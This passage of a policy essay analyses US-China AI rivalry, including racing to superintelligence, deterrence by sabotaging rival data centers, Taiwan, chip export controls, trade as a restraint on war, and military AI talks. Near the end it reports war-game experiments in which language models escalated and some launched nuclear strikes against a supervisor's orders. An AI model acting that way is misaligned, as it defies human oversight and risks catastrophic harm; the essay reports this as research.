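Finally, the model assumes that both governments see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. But a government may not share its public's worries about AI. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

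### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that a race to superintelligence could end in an American defeat, a war or a loss of human control over AI. A race would also push armies to automate, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. States that are losing ground might even automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

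Fear of a rival's superintelligence might not lead to preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary computing. An attack would probably be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

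Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that China has not yet joined the race that American politicians describe. China's AI sector shows little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons programs, and Beijing doesn't publicly talk or act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that governments invested relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that almost everyone who constructed and promoted the race narrative was associated with the United States. Some of these people work for technology companies that benefit from it.

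Some evidence, however, suggests that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chinese companies have also worked hard to obtain foreign chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private, which weakens the argument that China's openness shows it is not racing. A government that was behind would also have good reason not to announce that it was racing.

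Most of this shows that Chinese companies are ambitious, not that the state has ordered a crash program. The physical evidence also suggests that it hasn't. A state running a crash program would probably concentrate its chips, but China's largest known AI data centers have less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest American one. A secret program that used scattered sites or stolen models would be harder to detect. For now, China seems to be competing hard in AI without staking everything on reaching superintelligence first.

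A US government that races because it believes China is racing may give China a reason to race that it previously lacked. But American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the fear of attack could prevent a race instead of causing a war. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would damage the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing data centers. Because every government would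 expect this, none would try. The paper presents this as a description of how great powers may soon deter one another, not as a call for attacks.

In Fearon's terms, sabotage gives the declining state an alternative to war. If an operation could keep the state's later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.2, peace would be worth 2.5 minus the cost of the operation, and the state would have no reason to fight as long as that cost was less than 0.1.

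Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage will remain easy. Companies could use their own AI to find and repair weaknesses, and even during wars, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. If missiles were the only way to stop a project, carrying out the threat would be much more dangerous. A government might also bomb a data center that it wrongly believed was training the decisive model.

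Deterrence also requires everyone to know which actions cross the line. That is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while companies release slightly better models every few months. Hiding a project would defeat the purpose of the threat, but revealing it would tell rivals where to strike. Destroying data centers wouldn't erase better algorithms, so an attack would usually only delay the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think a delay could be useful if a catastrophe seemed close.

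Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have raised a more basic objection: they question how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place the estimate by Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end of the range, and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette's work, among other sources, for their doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI program. In a 2025 RAND collection, Fearon himself argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

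If they are right, threats to bomb data centers won't deter much, because nobody will believe the threats. But preventive war would also be less likely, because a country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack has much less to fear from falling behind in AI. That is good news for supporters of an American lead. The danger of preventive war returns if the country's leaders stop believing that their weapons would survive.

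### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop American AI without a direct attack on the United States, because nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips pass through the island. China claims Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Critics of chip controls argue that they increase the risk of war. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war would have cut off China's supply as well as America's. With the controls in place, China would have much less to lose. Paul Triolo similarly fears that China could attack just before an American breakthrough. Critics also point to Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil.

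Even under export controls, China still has a lot to lose by invading Taiwan, because more than half of the computing power available to its companies comes from smuggled or rented chips, most of which Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Its companies can also buy ordinary Taiwanese chips legally. China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories, since they depend on Dutch lithography machines and foreign suppliers who would stop serving them. And if the controls slow China's military at all, they make an invasion slightly harder.

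Different export controls affect China's incentives to invade Taiwan in different ways. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives it less reason to keep Taiwan's factories running, whereas restrictions on chipmaking machines and spare parts make those factories less valuable to seize. The equipment restrictions therefore seem less likely to encourage an invasion, and they also do the most to limit Huawei.

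China probably could not win the AI competition by shutting down Taiwan. Huawei's chips for 2026 have just under 4 percent of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's. If TSMC stopped at the end of 2026, the chips already in American data centers would keep working, and Huawei would need 26 years at constant output to match what Nvidia shipped in 2026 alone. Huawei's output would presumably grow, but China would stay behind for years.

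A shutdown would, however, stop the United States from adding large numbers of new chips. This would matter most if Beijing believed that a breakthrough was close and needed several times as much computing power as America already had. Beijing could then see invading or blockading Taiwan as a last chance. Otherwise, chips are probably a minor motive compared with Beijing's old claim to the island, the military balance, and whether American forces would intervene. The arguments on both sides are inferences, because nobody has been able to measure how chip controls affect China's plans.

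### Whether equality is safer

Supporters of an American lead can reply that near-equality is more dangerous than a clear lead. Two evenly matched rivals may each think they can win, and neither can safely slow down. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are nearly equal. A clear leader also has more time to work on safety, if it chooses to.

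Their formulas give this reply only partial support. The table compares two equal states with a pair in which the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved the same way. As before, the numbers show the cost of a catastrophe relative to a safe victory:

| | Equal states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual race is stable if the cost is below | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| A mutual pause is stable if the cost is above | 1.6 | 3.6 |

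A clear lead makes a mutual race much less likely, as supporters say. But it also makes a mutual pause harder to maintain, because the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. When the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. An American lead could therefore persuade Washington to slow down without persuading Beijing to do the same.

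The risk of preventive war depends mostly on how fast the balance of power is changing, and the dangerous period is the shift between equality and a settled lead. In the earlier example, equality is peaceful if both sides expect it to last, because peace can be worth 2.9 to each state and war only 2.4. A settled lead is also peaceful, since a state whose chance of winning is 0.2 both now and later gets 0.9 from war and up to 1.7 from peace.

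Supporters could argue that much of this shift has already happened, because the United States has several times as much computing power as China. But the two countries' models are only months apart, and a decisive lead in superintelligence would still be a very large change. Even a state that is already weaker may fight to avoid falling further behind. If its chance of winning is 0.3 now and 0.1 later, war is worth 1.4 to it and peace at most 1.3.

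In Jervis's theory, two states of about equal strength can both feel secure when defense is easier than attack. But a state that makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than everyone else leaves the others unable to protect themselves from it, and they will arm in response. Near-equality in AI is therefore most dangerous if AI strongly favors attackers, which is still uncertain.

Katzke and Futerman recognize that a close race has one advantage, because a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack. But that rival also has more reason to neglect safety. A wide lead has the opposite effects. Whether a close race or a wide lead is worse depends on whether war or a loss of control is the greater danger, which can't be determined from the models.

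A wide lead may also be hard to keep. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for such short-lived advantages. The real gap was probably wider, because public tests tend to make the trailing country look closer than it is. Still, Chinese leaders who expect to catch up within a year have little reason to start a war. They would have far more reason if American models began to improve too quickly for China to keep up.

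## Whether trade prevents war, and whether selling chips counts

Both governments would be safer if they stood to lose something they valued in a war. Supporters of the framework strategy think trade can provide this. The chip industry argues that selling AI chips to China counts because it keeps China tied to American technology. There is decent but disputed evidence that trade reduces conflict, and much weaker evidence that chip sales keep China dependent.

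### Kant's three causes of peace

Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that three things would make war rarer. Republics should fight less because citizens who have to pay for wars and fight in them will be slow to approve them. A federation of states could settle disputes by law. Commerce would give every country a selfish reason to keep the peace. Political scientists have since turned these ideas into testable claims that democracy, shared institutions and trade each make conflict between two countries less likely.

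The claim about democracy has become narrower since Kant. Established democracies have almost never fought one another, but they often fight countries that aren't democracies, as the United States did in Iran in 2026. Because the claim now applies only when both countries are democracies, it doesn't cover the United States and China.

Trade could prevent war by giving both sides more to lose. In the earlier bargaining example, each side lost the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, so both preferred any split between 40 and 60 percent to war. If war also destroyed trade worth another tenth to each, the range would widen to between 30 and 70 percent. But James Morrow pointed out in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (1999) that this doesn't guarantee peace, because a government that knows its rival is afraid of losing trade can demand more.

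Trade also lets governments show how determined they are without fighting, because accepting economic damage over a dispute is more convincing than making a threat. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer made this argument in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China responded with 125 percent. Each government learned that the other would accept considerable economic damage, and a month later they agreed to large tariff cuts.

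### What the statistics show

Most studies treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation and test whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied the years 1886 to 1992. They measured trade dependence as a pair's trade divided by GDP, using the figure for the less dependent country. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure reduced the yearly risk of a dispute by 43 percent. The same increase in democracy reduced the risk by about a third, and the same increase in shared membership of international organizations reduced it by 24 percent. All three increases together reduced it by 71 percent.

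If a pair of countries has a 3 percent chance of a dispute each year, a 43 percent reduction in that chance would substantially lower the risk of at least one dispute over ten years, from 26 to 16 percent, but would not eliminate it.

Katherine Barbieri reached the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), finding that pairs of countries with extensive trade ties had more disputes between 1870 and 1938. Part of the disagreement comes from her measure of dependence, a partner's share of a country's total trade. Suppose one country's trade equals 10 percent of its GDP, and 60 percent of that trade is with its neighbor. Another country's trade equals its whole GDP, but only 10 percent is with its neighbor. Barbieri's measure makes the first country more dependent, even though trade with its neighbor equals only 6 percent of its GDP, compared with 10 percent for the second. Trade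 as a share of GDP is better for estimating what a war would cost, because it reflects how much of the economy would suffer.

Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development and open financial markets explain much of the peace that others attribute to democracy. In a chapter of *Economic Freedom of the World* (2005), he estimated that the least economically free countries were about 14 times as prone to conflict as the freest. He also wrote that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy at reducing conflict. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from dividing by an estimated effect of democracy that was close to zero. Allan Dafoe reworked the 2007 analysis in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) and found that democracy still mattered after he corrected several problems. Even if Gartzke is right,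 his argument provides limited reassurance about China, which tightly restricts the movement of money across its borders.

A harder problem is that peace also causes trade, since companies avoid customers in countries their government may soon be fighting. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects at once in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) and found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the earlier study had not properly accounted for countries' size and the distance between them. Large neighbors both trade and quarrel more, which can hide any reduction in conflict that trade brings. After correcting for this, Hegre and his colleagues found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade.

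Trade probably reduces conflict, but by an uncertain amount. The studies are even weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because most militarized disputes are much smaller and great-power wars are rare. American goods trade with China was about $580 billion in 2024, or 2 percent of American GDP and 3 percent of Chinese GDP. Most pairs of countries trade far less than that. But a government that believed its survival or Taiwan was at stake might accept losing that trade.

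### Why expectations matter more than present trade

Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that both the optimists and the pessimists overlook countries' expectations about future trade. A dependent country has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, its dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can. Present trade may be equally high in both cases.

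A simplified version of his argument is:

value of peace = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that trade continues, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the damage if a supplier cuts the country off. Suppose *B* is 3, *C* is 4 and going to war is worth −1. Peace is better only if the country thinks trade is at least 43 percent likely to continue. If stockpiles reduce the damage from a cutoff to 2, that threshold falls to 20 percent. If the damage falls to 0.5, the country has no economic reason to fight even when it is certain to lose the trade.

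China's own chip industry therefore makes a war over chips less likely, although it also weakens American leverage. Supporters of both controls and sales tend to treat Chinese self-reliance as simply bad for the United States, which overlooks this benefit.

### Europe in 1914

The First World War is the usual counterexample to the idea that trade brings peace. Britain was Germany's best customer in 1913, and European trade was at record levels. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable. He hoped governments would recognize this, but he didn't claim that war was impossible, though people often say he did.

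Copeland explains the First World War through Germany's declining expectations about trade. German industry needed foreign ore, oil and markets, while Britain, France and Russia controlled huge territories and could close them to German goods. British politicians had campaigned for tariffs that favored the empire. German leaders worried about this, but in July 1914 they seem to have worried more about how strong Russia's army would be by 1917. The case therefore fits a theory of preventive war better than one about trade.

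In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the theory that trade prevents war in a different way. They note that the First World War began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were less economically integrated than the powers of western Europe, and that France and Germany had settled earlier crises over Morocco without fighting. This supports part of the theory, but it also shows that trade between two countries offers little protection when their allies start a war. Heavy trade between the United States and China might also do little to contain a war that began over Taiwan.

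### Japan in 1941

Japan's case is closer to Copeland's theory. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch government took similar steps. Roosevelt may not have intended to end all oil sales, but the officials who handled the licenses never released the money to pay for any. Japan had enough oil for about two years at most. Its leaders could give in to American demands and withdraw from China, watch the navy run out of fuel, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. They chose to seize the oil, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

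The American oil embargo of 1941 explains the timing of the attack on Pearl Harbor better than it explains Japanese expansion. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 with the help of American oil. Continued sales might have delayed a Pacific war while making Japan stronger.

The embargo differs from the chip controls in important ways:

| | Oil for Japan, 1941 | AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026 |
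|---|---|---|
| What the buyer lost | Almost all its imported oil | Legal access to the best chips and some of the machines to make them |
| Effect on existing supplies | Stocks shrank every month | Chips already in China keep working |
| What conquest could win | Working oil fields | Taiwanese factories that need foreign machines and parts |
| Other trade | Nearly all of it stopped | Most of it continues |
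| Condition for ending it | Withdrawal from China | None stated |

The second row matters most. A navy without fuel can't sail, but a data center without new chips can do as much work next year as it does today, though it falls behind its competitors. If everyone else's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a country that added no chips would see its computing power relative to theirs fall to 40 percent of its starting level after one year and 16 percent after two. China is adding chips, so its position is much less desperate than Japan's was.

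The chip controls are worse in one respect. Japan knew what Washington wanted, whereas American officials have never told China what it could do to get the controls lifted, so Beijing has no reason to expect them to end.

### Dependence as a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how global trade can give one government power over others. Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, such as a payment network or a dominant supplier. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut an enemy out. In 2012, for example, the European Union, under American pressure, made the Belgian network SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, which had great difficulty moving money abroad as a result.

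The chip controls work the same way, since nearly every advanced chip factory needs American technology. China's best equivalent is rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and drones. They aren't especially rare, but China refines about 90 percent of the supply and makes most of the magnets.

China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. In October, China announced a much wider rule, modeled on American controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Officials would review each sale for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

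Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October rule for a year. In return, the United States suspended, also for a year, a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Washington had treated its export controls as non-negotiable security measures, but China had now made it suspend one as part of a deal.

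Bresnick concludes that Washington accepted a "tech détente" out of fear over rare earths. The timing supports him, but Nvidia also spent months lobbying for chip sales, and the two influences are hard to separate. The truce didn't remove the threat. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) writes that GE Aerospace and the electronics company Coherent still couldn't obtain rare earths when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced after that visit, much as it had after the meeting in South Korea, that China would address American concerns about shortages.

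Export restrictions also become less effective each time a country uses them, because buyers turn to other suppliers. Japan built up other suppliers after China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, and the Pentagon bought a stake in an American rare earth producer in July 2025. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of its leverage for some time.

The United States could soon depend on China for older, ordinary chips as well. Almost every electronic device needs them, including most weapons. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese overproduction of these chips could drive other manufacturers out of business.

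China is still more vulnerable than the United States to shocks in the supply of chips in general. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it is 2.7 times as exposed. The researchers used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips into the products that contain them. They then modeled the effects of a crisis in Taiwan and of the two economies separating. China's greater exposure makes sense because its factories assemble so much of the world's electronics. Such tables usually describe the economy of a few years earlier, so they may understate how much the United States now relies on Taiwanese chips for AI.

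A country that is 2.7 times as exposed should be more reluctant to start a war over Taiwan, but by Copeland's reasoning, only while it expects to keep getting chips if it stays at peace. Every new American or Chinese control makes the other country less sure that its supply will continue.

### The H20 and H200 as a test

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the best-known case for selling China weaker chips. He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology while the United States kept its best chips. If he was right, Chinese companies would buy what the United States allowed, Huawei would lose customers, and Beijing would have less reason to develop its own chips.

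The first trial was Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The US government began requiring a license for the chip that month, then allowed sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had such flaws. Its H20 sales for August to October were only about $50 million.

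The H200 was a much more attractive offer than the H20. It is roughly six times as powerful, and it computes about as fast as an H100 with more and faster memory. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved customers in China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the conditions, which included checks on customers to prevent military use and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. The US government would also collect 25 percent of the price, which it did by bringing the chips through the United States and charging a tariff, presumably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

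Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then pressed his staff to approve chip exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial," Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. About ten Chinese companies had American permission by then.

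Beijing was the main obstacle. It decided that month to let companies apply for a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept pursuing self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

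| | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American permission, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total that Beijing considered in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |

The last figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion.

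These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but a Chinese university paid roughly $60,000 each for two H200s in October. At $30,000 each, the money would buy 80,000 chips, which fits better with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may therefore belong to suppliers who haven't sold them yet, or the reported number may be too high.

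### Why China bought so few

Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government let them have. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. According to Bresnick, Beijing pursued this by telling data center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and reportedly by telling AI labs to use Chinese chips for running models.

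If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, this choice deprived China of computing power equal to about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of its total. Under the assumptions used earlier for the chip gap, those chips would have shortened China's lag by about a month and let it run a fifth more copies of its models.

Chinese companies could also get better chips elsewhere, which made refusing the H200 easier. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow in China. Some of that training may have happened in foreign data centers. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule on those data centers to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times a year of Nvidia's H200 sales to China at the last quarter's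 rate. Chinese companies still depended heavily on American chips, but mostly on ones outside China.

The H200 episode contradicted the claim that selling second-tier chips keeps China dependent. A seller can keep a buyer dependent only if the buyer cooperates, and the Chinese government could see Lutnick's aim because he had stated it on television. The episode also gives less reason to fear that any relaxation of the rules would flood China with American chips.

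Supporters of sales can answer that the offer came too late. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that the controls had already made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of Chinese investment. He doubts that American companies would get the market back even without the controls. Bresnick concludes from much the same facts that the United States may as well enforce the controls, because China knows that Washington could cut it off at any time and won't be persuaded by a pause to stop building its own industry.

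Both are in effect applying Copeland's idea about expectations. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200, and then restricted the foreign data centers that served Chinese companies. A Chinese official planning for 2030 could not sensibly rely on any of these decisions lasting. Selling chips steadily for ten years might have had a different effect, but nobody has tried it.

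### Which trade could restrain a war

To discourage war, trade should be large, both sides should expect it to last, and stopping it should hurt quickly. It should also do little to strengthen the other side's military. AI chips do badly on almost all of these counts:

| Trade | Effect of cutting it off | Military value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, food and medicine | Large losses for both sides within weeks or months | Low |
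| Aircraft, parts and maintenance | Growing losses as parts wear out | Some, especially from engines |
| Rented computing power | The service stops at once | Indirect, through the models it helps train |
| Finished AI chips | Little at first, because existing chips keep working | High |
| Machines and memory for making AI chips | Chinese production slows over months or years | Highest over the long run |

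At last quarter's rate, a year of H200 sales to China would total less than $10 billion, under 2 percent of US-China goods trade in 2024. Losing those sales would have little effect on a decision about war, and by then China would already have the chips. Renting out computing power gives the United States more leverage than selling chips, but customers can keep the models they train on rented chips, so renting is safest when the amount of computing power is too small to train a frontier model.

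Ordinary trade is a better candidate than chip sales for preventing war. At the May 2026 summit, according to Harding, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion worth of American farm products a year. Farm purchases of that size are less than a tenth of a percent of either country's GDP, far too little to deter either from war. The hundreds of billions of dollars of trade in phones, machinery and other everyday goods matters much more, and it can continue without either country selling the other advanced chips.

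Both countries could make this trade safer by keeping stockpiles and second suppliers for essential goods, which for the United States include rare earths and ordinary chips. A country that can survive a two-year cutoff has less reason to panic when relations get worse, and its rival gains less by threatening to cut it off. Complete self-sufficiency would go too far, because it would remove the economic losses that make war unattractive.

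The two governments also agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods." The White House hasn't said which goods are sensitive. A short, stable list would let companies on both sides plan for years of trade in everything else. If the list grows every time relations get worse, Beijing will expect the remaining trade to disappear too, and that trade will do less to prevent war.

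## What rivals can agree on military AI and how it can be checked

Agreed limits could address the particular ways AI might start a war or make one worse. Trade does little about these, though it can make a war more expensive. Rivals don't have to trust each other to make a deal, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. In 2026 Washington and Beijing took a few small steps toward limits on military AI, while talks at the United Nations failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

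### Agreement without trust

Enemies can keep an agreement if they share a danger, set limits that both recognize, can see when the other breaks them, and can punish violations. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 met all four conditions. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range, and neither navy wanted a collision to start a war. The agreement banned specific behavior, such as simulating an attack by aiming guns at the other side's ships, without requiring either side to give up weapons. Crews could see a breach for themselves, and a navy that broke the rules could expect the same treatment in return.

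A high chance of detection and a heavy penalty can partly replace each other. Suppose keeping a deal is worth *A* to a state, cheating without getting caught is worth *C*, and getting caught costs it *P*, all compared with having no deal. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of getting caught ≥ (*C* − *A*) / (*C* + *P*)

If *A* is 2, the required chances are:

| Value of undetected cheating | If a cheat only loses the deal | If a cheat also pays a penalty of 2 |
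|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 75% | 60% |

Weak monitoring can therefore be enough for a rule that nobody gains much by breaking, but not for a limit on a weapon that might decide a war. Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. If they have a 30 percent chance of catching a cheat each year, they have a 51 percent chance over two years but only an 11 percent chance over four months. Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, so a few months of undetected cheating could change who is ahead.

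Rival governments can agree most easily on the danger of a war that neither chose. A text on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing includes a warning that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe experiments that put language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five models in a 2024 experiment tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Twelve newer models gave similar results in 2025, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old and the crises were invented, so the experiments don't predict what a current military system would do, but they show why a leader might not want to hand such decisions to AI, whatever the rival does.

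### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

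The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning systems and intelligence reports that a president relies on to make it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would be much larger. An officer who sees only an AI system's conclusion, without the evidence behind it, would have less reason to doubt it.

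The two governments returned to the subject when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He said China was interested because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

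Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos Preview as hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while China's telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. That worry would give Beijing a reason to talk, which fits Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when the United States leads. But hackers can also use China's own open-weight models against Chinese networks, so Beijing would have some reason to talk even if its AI were as advanced as America's.

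Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the most concrete commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." The White House published matching commitments on the dialogue and the channel. It called the technology "super intelligence" and said China had agreed to the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

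Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

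Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, which are the only known source for this understanding. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own position rather than something both leaders agreed on.

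| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Faster work on military crisis communication, September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Humans involved in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Only a general remark by Xi about human control |

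Bessent's two wordings also differ widely in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing which truck to hit, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of a war or a very large strike. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Trump has shown little interest in anything stricter. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global AI regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. His administration had tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the meeting. The meeting still went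 ahead, so export controls and narrow safety agreements can evidently coexist.

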